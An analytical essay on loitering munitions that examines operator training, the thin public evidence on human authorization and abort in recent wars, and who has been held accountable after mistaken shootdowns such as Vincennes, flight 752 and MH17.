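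These were trial courses, and they do not yet fully cover loitering munitions. The Marine Corps said it would add training for its Organic Precision Fires systems, which include a light loitering munition for infantry, as those systems entered service. The 1st Marine Division's attack course certifies students in first-person-view piloting, in which the operator steers using the view from the drone's camera, according to the division's *Attack Drone Operators Course*. The operator of a munition that flies itself needs less of that skill and more practice at recognizing targets, deciding when to commit and knowing when it is too late to abort.

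Leaders receive much less instruction. The attack drone leader course lasts two days and is open to sergeants and above. It covers the system's capabilities, threat assessment and coordination with other fires, and it qualifies leaders to plan the use of attack drones in a unit's operations. The message sets a minimum rank for taking the course but does not specify who may approve a launch, which would normally depend on the rules of engagement and how much authority a commander has delegated.

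Loitering munitions are moving to smaller units. An article from SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, said they were "reserved for the upper echelons" and criticized practising once a year, or on a static range, as unrealistic. The U.S. Marine Corps intends its light munition for squads and platoons. A platoon that has to ask a distant headquarters for approval each time would lose much of the benefit of carrying the weapon, though this doesn't mean a squad leader may approve a strike alone.

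The Marines have introduced OPF-Light quickly. Two infantry battalions were to receive it in early 2026 for unit-run training alongside operational testing (Vander Velde, *On the Frontlines of Precision*, 2025). By April the test was complete, and the service was still using Marines' feedback to refine the training (Vander Velde, *Marine Corps Completes the Early Capability Release of OPF-Light*, 2026). Wider fielding was due around June (Breaking Defense, *Marines to field light loitering munition to operational units in ‘June timeframe’*, 2026).

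The service has to certify its operators while the course is still changing, which is hard to do well, although learning from early users is a good way to find problems that designers missed. Vander Velde's account of the test covers mission planning, positive identification and a simulated engagement, but doesn't mention an abort or a lost link. Testers may have tried both. If not, the battalions could do so fairly cheaply on a simulator, by having a civilian walk into view at 400 metres in one run and at 80 metres in the next. Operators should be able to stop the first attack. After the second, an instructor should ask them what they could have seen before they committed.

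## The public record of loitering munitions in combat

An operator who watches live video and can call off a loitering munition's dive ought to make fewer mistakes than a crew that watches symbols. Armies have used these weapons in several wars since 2016, but outsiders rarely learn who chose a target or whether anyone tried to abort an attack. The 2023 report by Bode and Watts, one of the fullest public studies, combines their catalogue of 24 munitions with accounts of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh (2020) and Ukraine (up to January 2023).

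Bode and Watts argue that the operator's role has been shrinking. With many newer munitions, operators no longer have to steer or keep the target in view by hand, and with some they may only have to approve what the software proposes. Bode and Watts think this can make control over a particular target "more nominal than meaningful". The range of targets has also widened. The earliest loitering munitions targeted radars, but 13 of the 24 munitions are mainly for attacking people and unarmoured vehicles, and several makers advertise theirs for fighting in cities.

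The sample covers companies in ten countries, and at least 16 states have bought the weapons. Bode and Watts picked munitions from leading producers, newer producers and recent wars, and included a few that never entered service. Because the sample is not random, a percentage of the 24 munitions cannot be read as a percentage of those in use. They relied on material from manufacturers and defence ministries where they could, and otherwise on the defence press and social media. Watts and Bode (2023) say in the companion *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* that they do not know whether armies have fielded the automated features it lists. Their evidence therefore shows much more about what the designs make possible than about what operators do in combat.

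They also worry that soldiers who launch small munitions close to the front, perhaps under fire, will have little capacity to question the software's suggestions. That is plausible, but they infer it largely from air defence cases like the Patriot shootdowns, not from observing people who use these weapons.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim about an autonomous attack rests on one paragraph in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The paragraph describes a 2020 offensive by forces allied to the government in Tripoli, in which armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the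 operator and the munition".

The Panel claimed less than the headlines that followed. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked which convoy, and the paragraph gives no date or place for any single Kargu-2 strike. A munition that does not require a link may still have one, with an operator approving the attack. Even an attack with no link would not prove that software chose the target, because a munition that flies to coordinates entered before launch doesn't need a link either. The Panel called the capability "fire, forget and find", which suggests searching, but it did not describe a case in which a Kargu-2 searched for and found a target.

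The Panel also did not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out. The next paragraph of the Panel's report mentions "significant casualties", but grammatically the phrase refers to losses of Pantsir air defence systems, not people. The Panel's account of the fighting drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis and social media commentary, a mixture that outsiders cannot check.

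STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied the claim. Its chief executive said in June 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, and the denial contradicted its earlier advertising. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed how it described the drone rather than the drone itself. If they are right, the Kargu-2 may well be able to attack without an operator. It did reach Libya, but nobody has publicly shown that it attacked without an operator there.

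The Panel also listed a Harpy, the Israeli munition that dives on a matching radar without further approval, among the weapons that reached the Tripoli side in 2020. A Harpy attack would have been a much clearer example of a weapon selecting its own target, but the table records only a transfer.

### The Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh

In April 2016, during fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, a munition hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven of them. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry blamed an Azerbaijani Harop, and video from the time appears to show one over the area.

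Some commentators asked whether these were the first people killed by a "killer robot." The manufacturer says a Harop operator picks the target on video, which would mean they were not. Even if an operator chose the bus, whether that choice was justified depends on what the operator knew about the passengers, from intelligence or from watching people board, because a bus full of volunteers looks the same from above as a bus full of commuters. The public has no information about what the operator knew.

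In the 2020 war Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, along with two other Israeli types, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker. It reportedly flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control towards Armenian air defences as bait. The analyst Joël Postma, quoted by Bode and Watts, says the Harops picked up the radars' signals when the batteries tracked the biplanes, and then dived on them. If so, a seeker found the targets, though an operator may still have used the camera image to approve each attack. IAI says a person chooses every Harop target, so at least one of the two accounts is incomplete. Video of a burning radar would not show whether a person chose it as the target.

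Elbit Systems, which makes the SkyStriker, says operators can abort an attack up to two seconds before impact. This is one of the few public figures for an abort limit, though the operator would presumably have to decide earlier. The figure is a sales claim, and Bode and Watts's accounts of Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh include no attack that an operator called off.

### Wreckage and brochures in Ukraine

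Both sides have used loitering munitions in Ukraine far more often than anyone did in the earlier wars. In March 2022 people in Kyiv began photographing unexploded Russian KUB loitering munitions. One had come down on a tall building in the central Podil district and set the roof on fire. The wreckage is good evidence that Russia sent a weapon with a fragmentation warhead over a city, but it doesn't show whether someone aimed the KUB at that building, it malfunctioned, or jamming sent it off course.

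English-language reports soon stated that the KUB used artificial intelligence to recognize its targets. Bode and Watts traced the claim to a fact sheet about a technology that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, was developing, but which does not mention the KUB. ZALA Aero says the KUB attacks coordinates that are entered by hand or come from an image. Bode and Watts take the second option to mean that operators may load a picture of a target for the munition to look for, but they could not tell whether a person then checks the match.

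ZALA also makes the Lancet-3, which Russia began using in large numbers in October 2022. It sends video back to its operator, who can inspect a target before the attack, but the company also describes it as able to locate and strike a target autonomously. The two descriptions may apply to different modes. A clip of a Lancet closing on a gun shows that the camera and video link worked for at least part of the flight, but it usually doesn't show whether the operator found the gun or approved a box that software had drawn around it.

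AeroVironment describes the Switchblade, an American munition sent to Ukraine, as needing "positive target confirmation" before a strike. The technology reporter David Hambling, whom Bode and Watts quote, thinks the operator of a smarter version might do little more than confirm a target the weapon had already found. That would take only a short burst of communication, which is harder to jam than a continuous control link. The operator would also spend less time watching the target.

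### Jamming and the final approach

Jamming has since pushed both armies towards drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Some unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, so the operator can see the video and steer until impact. Others use onboard guidance for the final approach. The operator marks a target on the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the signal drops.

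A person still picks the particular vehicle that a drone with this kind of onboard guidance attacks, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the US definitions. But if jamming cuts the link 500 metres from the target, nobody can call off the attack during the last 18 seconds of a drone's flight at 100 km/h. The software may also lose the target behind smoke and lock on to something similar next to it. Without the guidance, a jammed drone would probably have missed or crashed, which wasted the drone but sometimes spared people nearby.

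Letting software search an area and attack whatever fits a description is a larger step than letting it follow a target a person has marked. But a program that can follow a truck through a few seconds of bad video has already solved part of the problem of recognizing trucks. A company that advertises "AI targeting" could mean either capability. The difference is whether a person had marked that particular object before the link went down.

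The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has added many attacks to the record. Wired-Gov's *Clear Warning* (2026), a commentary from that May, called it the first major war between states in which both sides had used loitering munitions and drones from the start. How many of these attacks involved loitering munitions depends heavily on the definition. Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, normally flies to coordinates that a person enters before launch, and Bode and Watts leave it out of their catalogue because it is not designed to loiter. The software in such a drone does not choose the target, and there is usually no operator watching who could abort the attack. Heavy use of these drones is therefore poor evidence about whether authorization and abort controls work.

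### Live video and full control

The strongest evidence about human control comes from short-range drones, which are related to loitering munitions. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a report by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, examines attacks by these drones, most of which send their operators live video. Some dive into the target and explode, much like a small loitering munition, while others drop a grenade or a mine and can attack again. The operator is usually within about 30 kilometres and selects each target.

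These attacks hit people who were plainly civilians, which suggests that live video and full control are not enough to secure lawful use. The mission verified that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. It documented at least 237 attacks that hurt people in civilian cars and buses, and 29 on ambulances and first responders. In October 2024, near Kherson, a 68-year-old man noticed a drone following his car. He got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The operator dropped a shell on him, but he survived.

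The mission also reviewed more than 100 videos that pro-Russian channels had posted from the Kherson region. Operators scanned wide areas and then homed in on moving cars, in some cases apparently the first they saw. In other cases, operators wounded people, kept the drone overhead and had time to look again before dropping a second munition. The mission concluded that operators had violated the rules of distinction and precaution, and that some attacks might be war crimes.

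In October 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces' recurrent drone attacks on civilians amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. According to JusticeInfo's *UN probe finds new Russian crimes against humanity in Ukraine*, the commission had by then found such attacks along 300 kilometres of Ukrainian-held territory, up from 100 in May, and attributed them to a coordinated policy of driving civilians out.

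These operators had most of what the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. They could see the target, they had time, they could hold fire, and in many cases there was a recording. That makes them much easier to blame fairly than the tactical director who gave an order without realizing what it would do. But these advantages did not protect the people on the ground. With precise control and an abort button, an operator can spare a cyclist or deliberately hit the cyclist in the back, depending on orders, discipline and the operator's own intentions.

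Software would not necessarily have done better. An army with a policy of driving out civilians could set its target criteria to match. It would also no longer depend on operators who might refuse to carry out an attack.

Some of these cases may not have been deliberate attacks on civilians. Men made up about two-thirds of the casualties, compared with 50 to 55% for other weapons in the Kherson region, and the mission suggests that operators may have assumed that men were soldiers. The mission's figures fit this fairly well. Men were 72% of those hit on foot, bicycles or mopeds, where an operator can pick out one person, but only 42% of those hit on buses. The figures could also reflect men spending more time outdoors near the front and fewer of them taking the bus.

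The figures cannot be used to compare the two armies. The mission attributed 89% of the casualties to Russian attacks in government-held territory, but it had no footage from Ukrainian drones to review because none was public. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that the monitors find it increasingly hard to verify casualties in occupied areas.

### How strong each claim is

Each kind of source is useful for a different question. An official inquiry can interview witnesses and compare accounts, though each conclusion is only as firm as the evidence for it. Investigators can identify a weapon from its wreckage, but seldom its operating mode. Video can prove that an event happened. Manufacturers know their products best but have a commercial interest in presenting them favorably.

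| Claim | Best public source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operators attacked people who were visibly civilians | Official inquiry; UN monitoring, with geolocated video | Strong |
| The Kargu-2 reached Libya | Official inquiry | Strong |
| A Kargu-2 attacked there without an operator's approval | One ambiguous passage in the same inquiry; the maker denies it | Unproven |
| A Harop hit the bus in 2016 | Statement by the side that was attacked; video of a Harop in the area | Fair for the strike; no evidence of what the operator knew |
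| Russia used KUBs over Kyiv in 2022 | Wreckage | Strong for the weapon; no evidence of its mode |
| The KUB recognizes targets with AI | Fact sheet that does not mention the KUB | Very weak |
| Lancets hit Ukrainian guns and air defences | Battlefield video | Strong for individual hits; no error rate |
| Operators can abort a SkyStriker until two seconds before impact | Manufacturer statement | Weak as evidence about combat |

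### Why published video cannot give an error rate

Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted strike videos daily during the 2020 war and showed them on big screens in Baku. Russia and Ukraine have both published many since. Few of these videos show a mistake, but that doesn't mean mistakes are rare, because each side chooses which videos to publish.

Suppose one army makes 1,000 attacks and hits the wrong target in 50, while another makes 1,000 and hits the wrong target in 400. If each publishes 200 clips of its successes and none of its mistakes, both public records show the same results. If the 200 clips were a random sample of an army's attacks, a statistician could be about 95% confident that its true error rate was below 1.5%. The clips put no upper limit on the error rate because each army chose which ones to publish.

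The captions may also be wrong. A local official in Antonivka, near Kherson, told the UN mission that a drone had killed a 71-year-old man as he walked down the street. Those responsible then posted the video and described him as a Ukrainian soldier. Anyone who relied on the caption would have counted the killing as a successful strike.

Selection can also make unlawful attacks look more common than they are. The clips the mission reviewed came from channels willing to publish attacks on civilians, so the share of unlawful attacks among them does not indicate the share among all drone attacks. The clips are good evidence of what the operators could see in those attacks. The mission's casualty count has a similar limit, because nobody outside the armies knows how many attacks the operators made or decided against.

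Aborted attacks would be the best evidence in favour of the safeguard, but they are the hardest to observe. As with the false alarms that air defence crews reject, the public hears at most about the failures. The number of known failures doesn't show how often operators abort, since ten failures could come from 12 dives with two aborts or from 200 dives with 190. An army has little reason to publish footage of an attack that didn't happen, and it may not want the enemy to learn what makes its operators break off.

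The launching army could settle the matter from its logs if they recorded when the operator chose the target, when the link failed and whether anyone sent an abort command. The United States may have the longest record of such data. Bode and Watts found a 2015 award notice honouring an acquisition official for delivering more than 4,000 Switchblades, which American special forces had reportedly used in Afghanistan. The US military has not published how many it launched.

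## Who was held to account after mistaken engagements

When a military names someone as responsible before an engagement, it implies that this person will be held accountable for it. The consequences of mistaken shootdowns since 1988 have ranged from a medal to a life sentence, and have not closely matched how careless the people involved were.

### The American cases

The Army board recommended that the Patriot tactical director receive a reprimand, which is a letter of criticism signed by a general. It needs no trial, but it can end an officer's career if it goes into the permanent file. Hawley does not record whether a general issued the letter. Hawley objected that the board was judging with hindsight, and also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

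Nobody was disciplined after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. The head of Central Command recommended a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. The captain, Will Rogers, completed his tour and in 1990 received the Legion of Merit for his service in command from 1987 to 1989, with a citation that did not mention the shootdown.

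The Air Force went further after its pilots shot down two Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994. It charged one of the pilots with 26 counts of negligent homicide but dropped the charges before trial. It also court-martialled an officer from the radar aircraft that had been controlling the area, but the court acquitted him.

Navy officials said the captain of USS Gettysburg left in a scheduled change of command, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), a Military.com report. The captain had held the post for about two years. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) states that the captain "was relieved" in January 2025, which can sound like a firing, but in the Navy one officer relieves another at every change of command.

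The Navy redacted the names and any punishments from its Gettysburg report. According to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that people had faced "accountability actions" but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The Navy was more open about the carrier Harry S. Truman's collision with a merchant vessel on the same deployment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command states that the Navy afterward removed the ship's captain for loss of confidence.

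The Navy has published individual punishments before. After a fire destroyed a warship in 2020, it named the captain, executive officer and senior enlisted sailor, who received punitive reprimands, and a retired vice admiral, who received a letter of censure, according to NIMJ's *US Navy punishes more than 20 sailors over fire that destroyed warship*. It could presumably have published any punishments in the Gettysburg case without revealing how Aegis works.

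Abraham writes in *Iran war* that it is too early to expect sanctions over the F-16 lost in December 2026 because the military has not released its complete findings.

### Iran's trial over flight 752

In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that the commander of the Tor battery received 13 years, of which ten are enforceable, and the other nine received one to three years each. The nine included members of the Tor's crew and staff from a regional operations centre, according to Aviacionline's *Iranian tribunal releases final ruling on Ukraine Boeing 737-800 missile strike case*.

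Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards Accused of Intentionally Downing Ukrainian Plane* reports that the commander received three years for the "semi-intentional homicide" of 176 people and ten for failing to follow orders. According to *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison*, the judiciary attributed the shot on its website to the commander's ignorance of the situation and mistaken belief that the target was hostile.

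Some of the families reject that account. Mohsen Asadi-Lari, whose two children died on the flight, told an Iranian news site that testimony in the case proved the attack was intentional. Human Rights Watch objected that the authorities never disclosed the critical evidence. Canada's forensic team thought the operator had probably misidentified the airliner. The team knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval.

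But the same team concluded that the operator would not have targeted the airliner without failures of planning and decision-making higher in the chain of command, according to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). It assessed that officials would have discussed the safety of the airspace at a high level. IranWire's *Flight 752 Khamenei Ordered IRGC Missile Systems Deployment Near Tehran Airport* reports, citing court documents, that the supreme leader ordered the battery's deployment. The published descriptions of the defendants do not mention anyone that senior.

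### The Dutch convictions over flight 17

In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko of murder for their parts in the deployment and use of the Buk launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17. It sentenced all three to life in prison in their absence and acquitted a fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov. None of the four was shown to have pressed the launch button, and the launcher's crew has not been publicly identified.

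The judges accepted that whoever fired may well have believed the target was a Ukrainian military aircraft, but this did not help the defendants. Although soldiers in a war may lawfully attack enemy military aircraft, the court held that these separatist fighters did not have that privilege, so they had no right to shoot down any aircraft.

### Four kinds of liability

| Kind | Who answers | State of mind required |
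|---|---|---|
| Administrative discipline | A member of the armed forces | Often none; poor judgement or a superior's loss of confidence can be enough |
| Criminal liability | Whoever committed or took part in the crime | Usually intent or knowledge; recklessness or serious negligence for some offences |
| Command responsibility | A commander, for crimes by subordinates | Knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them |
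| State compensation | The state | Usually none, though some treaties cover only intentional acts |

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directs the attack at them. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. An officer who fires at an airliner while honestly believing it is a fighter does not intend to attack civilians.

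A prosecutor can instead bring a charge based on negligence, such as dereliction of duty in American military law. The prosecutor must then prove that the accused took less care than a reasonable member of the forces would have in the same position. Bad training makes this harder to prove, because if the Army taught every crew to trust the missile symbol, a crew that trusted it behaved much like any other. The people who designed the training probably committed no crime, since providing an inadequate course is not usually an offence.

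Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, so it does not apply when a crew makes an honest mistake and commits no crime. It also covers only human subordinates. If an automated battery shoots down an airliner, the doctrine does not make the commander liable for what the battery did, though the commander could be guilty of their own offence, for example by recklessly switching on automatic mode next to an airport.

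The Iranian and Dutch cases ended in convictions because the defendants lacked permission. In the Iranian case, the Tor commander had no approval to fire, and in the Dutch case, the separatists had no right to fire at anything. The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg both had authority to engage. Assigning authority carefully beforehand may therefore make a later conviction less likely, because it removes the easiest charge to prove.

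Live video does not make punishment much more likely if the operator honestly misreads it. In August 2021 an American Reaper drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children. Its operators had followed a man's car for about eight hours because they believed he worked for Islamic State. An Air Force inspector general found mistakes but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

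The same reasoning would apply to a loitering munition with a video link. An operator who sees a cyclist with raised hands and attacks anyway has the intent required for murder, and the recording may prove it. If software chose the target, a prosecutor would have to look at the person who set the target description and launched the munition. The broader the description and the busier the area, the easier it would be to prove that this person knew the munition would hit civilians.

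### Who pays

States can compensate families without convicting anyone or admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on flight 655, without accepting legal liability. The payment was $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. Iran offered $150,000 to each bereaved family after flight 752, according to DW's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023).

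Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), filed at the International Court of Justice, repeats the government's claim that its forces fired without authorization and against regulations. It also maintains that Iran did not breach the aviation treaties. But under general international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders, so Iran may be right to blame the operator, but that does not by itself excuse the state.

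Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing two legal actions against Iran. One is a complaint to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, under a treaty that forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The council accepted jurisdiction by 21 votes to four, with eight abstentions, and Iran appealed. The other is a case at the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention, which concerns intentional attacks on aircraft, so Iran's claim of an honest mistake matters more there. PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, kept by the families' association, listed a new written filing in the appeal in March 2026.

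Ontario judges found Ukraine International Airlines negligent for failing to properly assess the risk of flying out of Tehran, and in August 2025 an appeal court upheld its duty to pay full compensation (The Canadian Press, *Court upholds ruling requiring airline to compensate families of Flight PS752 victims*, 2025). A civil court could hold the airline liable for what it should have known about the danger. The officials who kept the airspace open knew more, because only the military knew it had put missile batteries near the airport.

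### Whether the nearest operator takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Patriot case fits this well because the board singled out an officer who had seconds to act, while no public sanction is known against anyone who chose automatic mode, set the classification criteria or shortened the training.

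The other cases fit this pattern less closely. Iran gave its heaviest sentence to the battery commander but also punished people in an operations centre. The Dutch court convicted men who helped bring the launcher into use, but not its crew. Nobody on Vincennes was formally blamed, and on Gettysburg investigators mainly criticized the captain rather than the sailors who misread the tracks. In most of these cases, blame stopped at the last identifiable decision to use the weapon and seldom reached the people who had shaped that decision months earlier.

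This could have less sinister explanations than a cover-up. A shot can be traced to a particular time and person, while poor training and software faults result from dozens of budget and staffing decisions, each of which may look reasonable. A programme manager who postpones one repair to pay for another may never learn that a crew relied on the faulty part.

A military could make these earlier decisions easier to trace by requiring a signature whenever it sends a unit to war with a known fault or missing training. The Navy already has a similar practice. An official told Breaking Defense that fleet commanders certify ships to deploy only if they are manned, trained and equipped, but also acknowledged that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled. Somebody presumably certified Gettysburg, and an investigator could reasonably ask what that person knew about its identification equipment and why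 they accepted the risk.

### What commanders could have known

The main reply to complaints about scapegoating is that commanders have a duty to inform themselves. If ignorance were a complete excuse, a captain would be safer from blame by not asking whether the identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked. Navies have long held captains answerable for their ships even while the captains are asleep, partly to give them a reason to ask. The Gettysburg investigators relied on this duty when they faulted the captain.

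This seems right for administrative discipline, since removing an officer from command protects the next crew and does not require proof of a guilty mind. It is a poor basis for a prison sentence, because a captain can fail to ask a question without being reckless.

The same standard has to apply to the people who ran the Patriot programme. By Hawley's account, crews had reported near-shootdowns of friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and similar incidents occurred in later tests. The Army nevertheless reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training after that war. A warrant officer on the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns told Hawley that the 1992 paper on automation had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". If the tactical director should have worked out the truth in a few seconds, the people who ran the programme have a much weaker excuse, because the Army had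 11 years to act on the warning.

The fleet commander's written admission in the Gettysburg case is more than most senior officers have offered, but the redactions hide whether it had any consequences.

### What an investigator would need

Deciding what someone could have known requires a detailed record. For an air defence engagement or an attack by a loitering munition, it would have to answer at least these questions:

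| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | A recording of each screen or video feed as it appeared, including stale or missing IFF replies |
| Why did the track or object have that label? | Sensor data, software version, criteria, and every change of label with the person or rule behind it |
| What could the weapon do by itself? | Mode, weapons control status, launcher status and lost-link setting, with the author of each change |
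| Who ordered or questioned the shot? | Voice and text messages |
| Which faults did the crew know about? | Fault reports and notes from the shift handover |
| Did anyone try to stop it? | Abort commands, and whether the weapon received them |

All these records need the same clock. Suppose a director gives an order two seconds before a launch, but the launcher's recorder is three seconds behind. The log will show the launch one second before the order, making it seem that the director had nothing to do with it.

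With such a log, the Army board could have established whether the director's display showed automatic mode when the order went out, but not whether the director noticed. For that, investigators need to interview the crew soon afterwards, before crew members have read each other's accounts, and compare their answers with the recording. The Vincennes case is a good reason to use both interviews and recordings, since the crew remembered the airliner descending, which the ship's data contradicted.

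### Punishment, near misses and secrecy

Witnesses who expect punishment have a reason to say little. Civil aviation handles this partly by separating reports from penalties. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report errors confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

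Air defence units could use a similar system to report doubtful tracks and shots that a crew almost took. It would have to be outside the crew's chain of command, because a battalion commander may not welcome a report that makes the battalion look badly trained. The incident repository in the Senate's draft defense bill could hold the reports. Protection should not cover someone who falsifies a log or knowingly breaks an order to hold fire.

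The Gettysburg case suggests that such reports could be valuable. More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the IFF software fault was not limited to Gettysburg. A report from any of them that friendly jets were showing up as unknown might have exposed the problem before Gettysburg fired.

Learning from mistakes does not entirely replace punishment. According to the Air Force Times account of the investigation, the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat and that nobody seemed accountable. Their accounts of the night ended up on social media. People who were shot at by their own side are unlikely to trust a confidential process if they see neither a fix nor any consequences.

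Keeping the exact criteria a battery uses to recognize an airliner from the public is justified, because an enemy who knew them could try to make a missile look like an airliner. That risk does not justify withholding the criteria from other crews or from investigators with security clearance. Nor does it justify withholding the number of near misses, the rank of the people disciplined or the kind of failure they were disciplined for.

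Secrecy does the most harm when the state that fired also controls the evidence, as Iran did after flight 752. According to PS752 Justice, the ICAO council adopted an amendment to its accident investigation rules in March 2026 that addresses conflicts of interest. It takes effect in November 2028. Those rules cover civil aircraft, so an armed force that shoots down a military jet will still decide how much to reveal.
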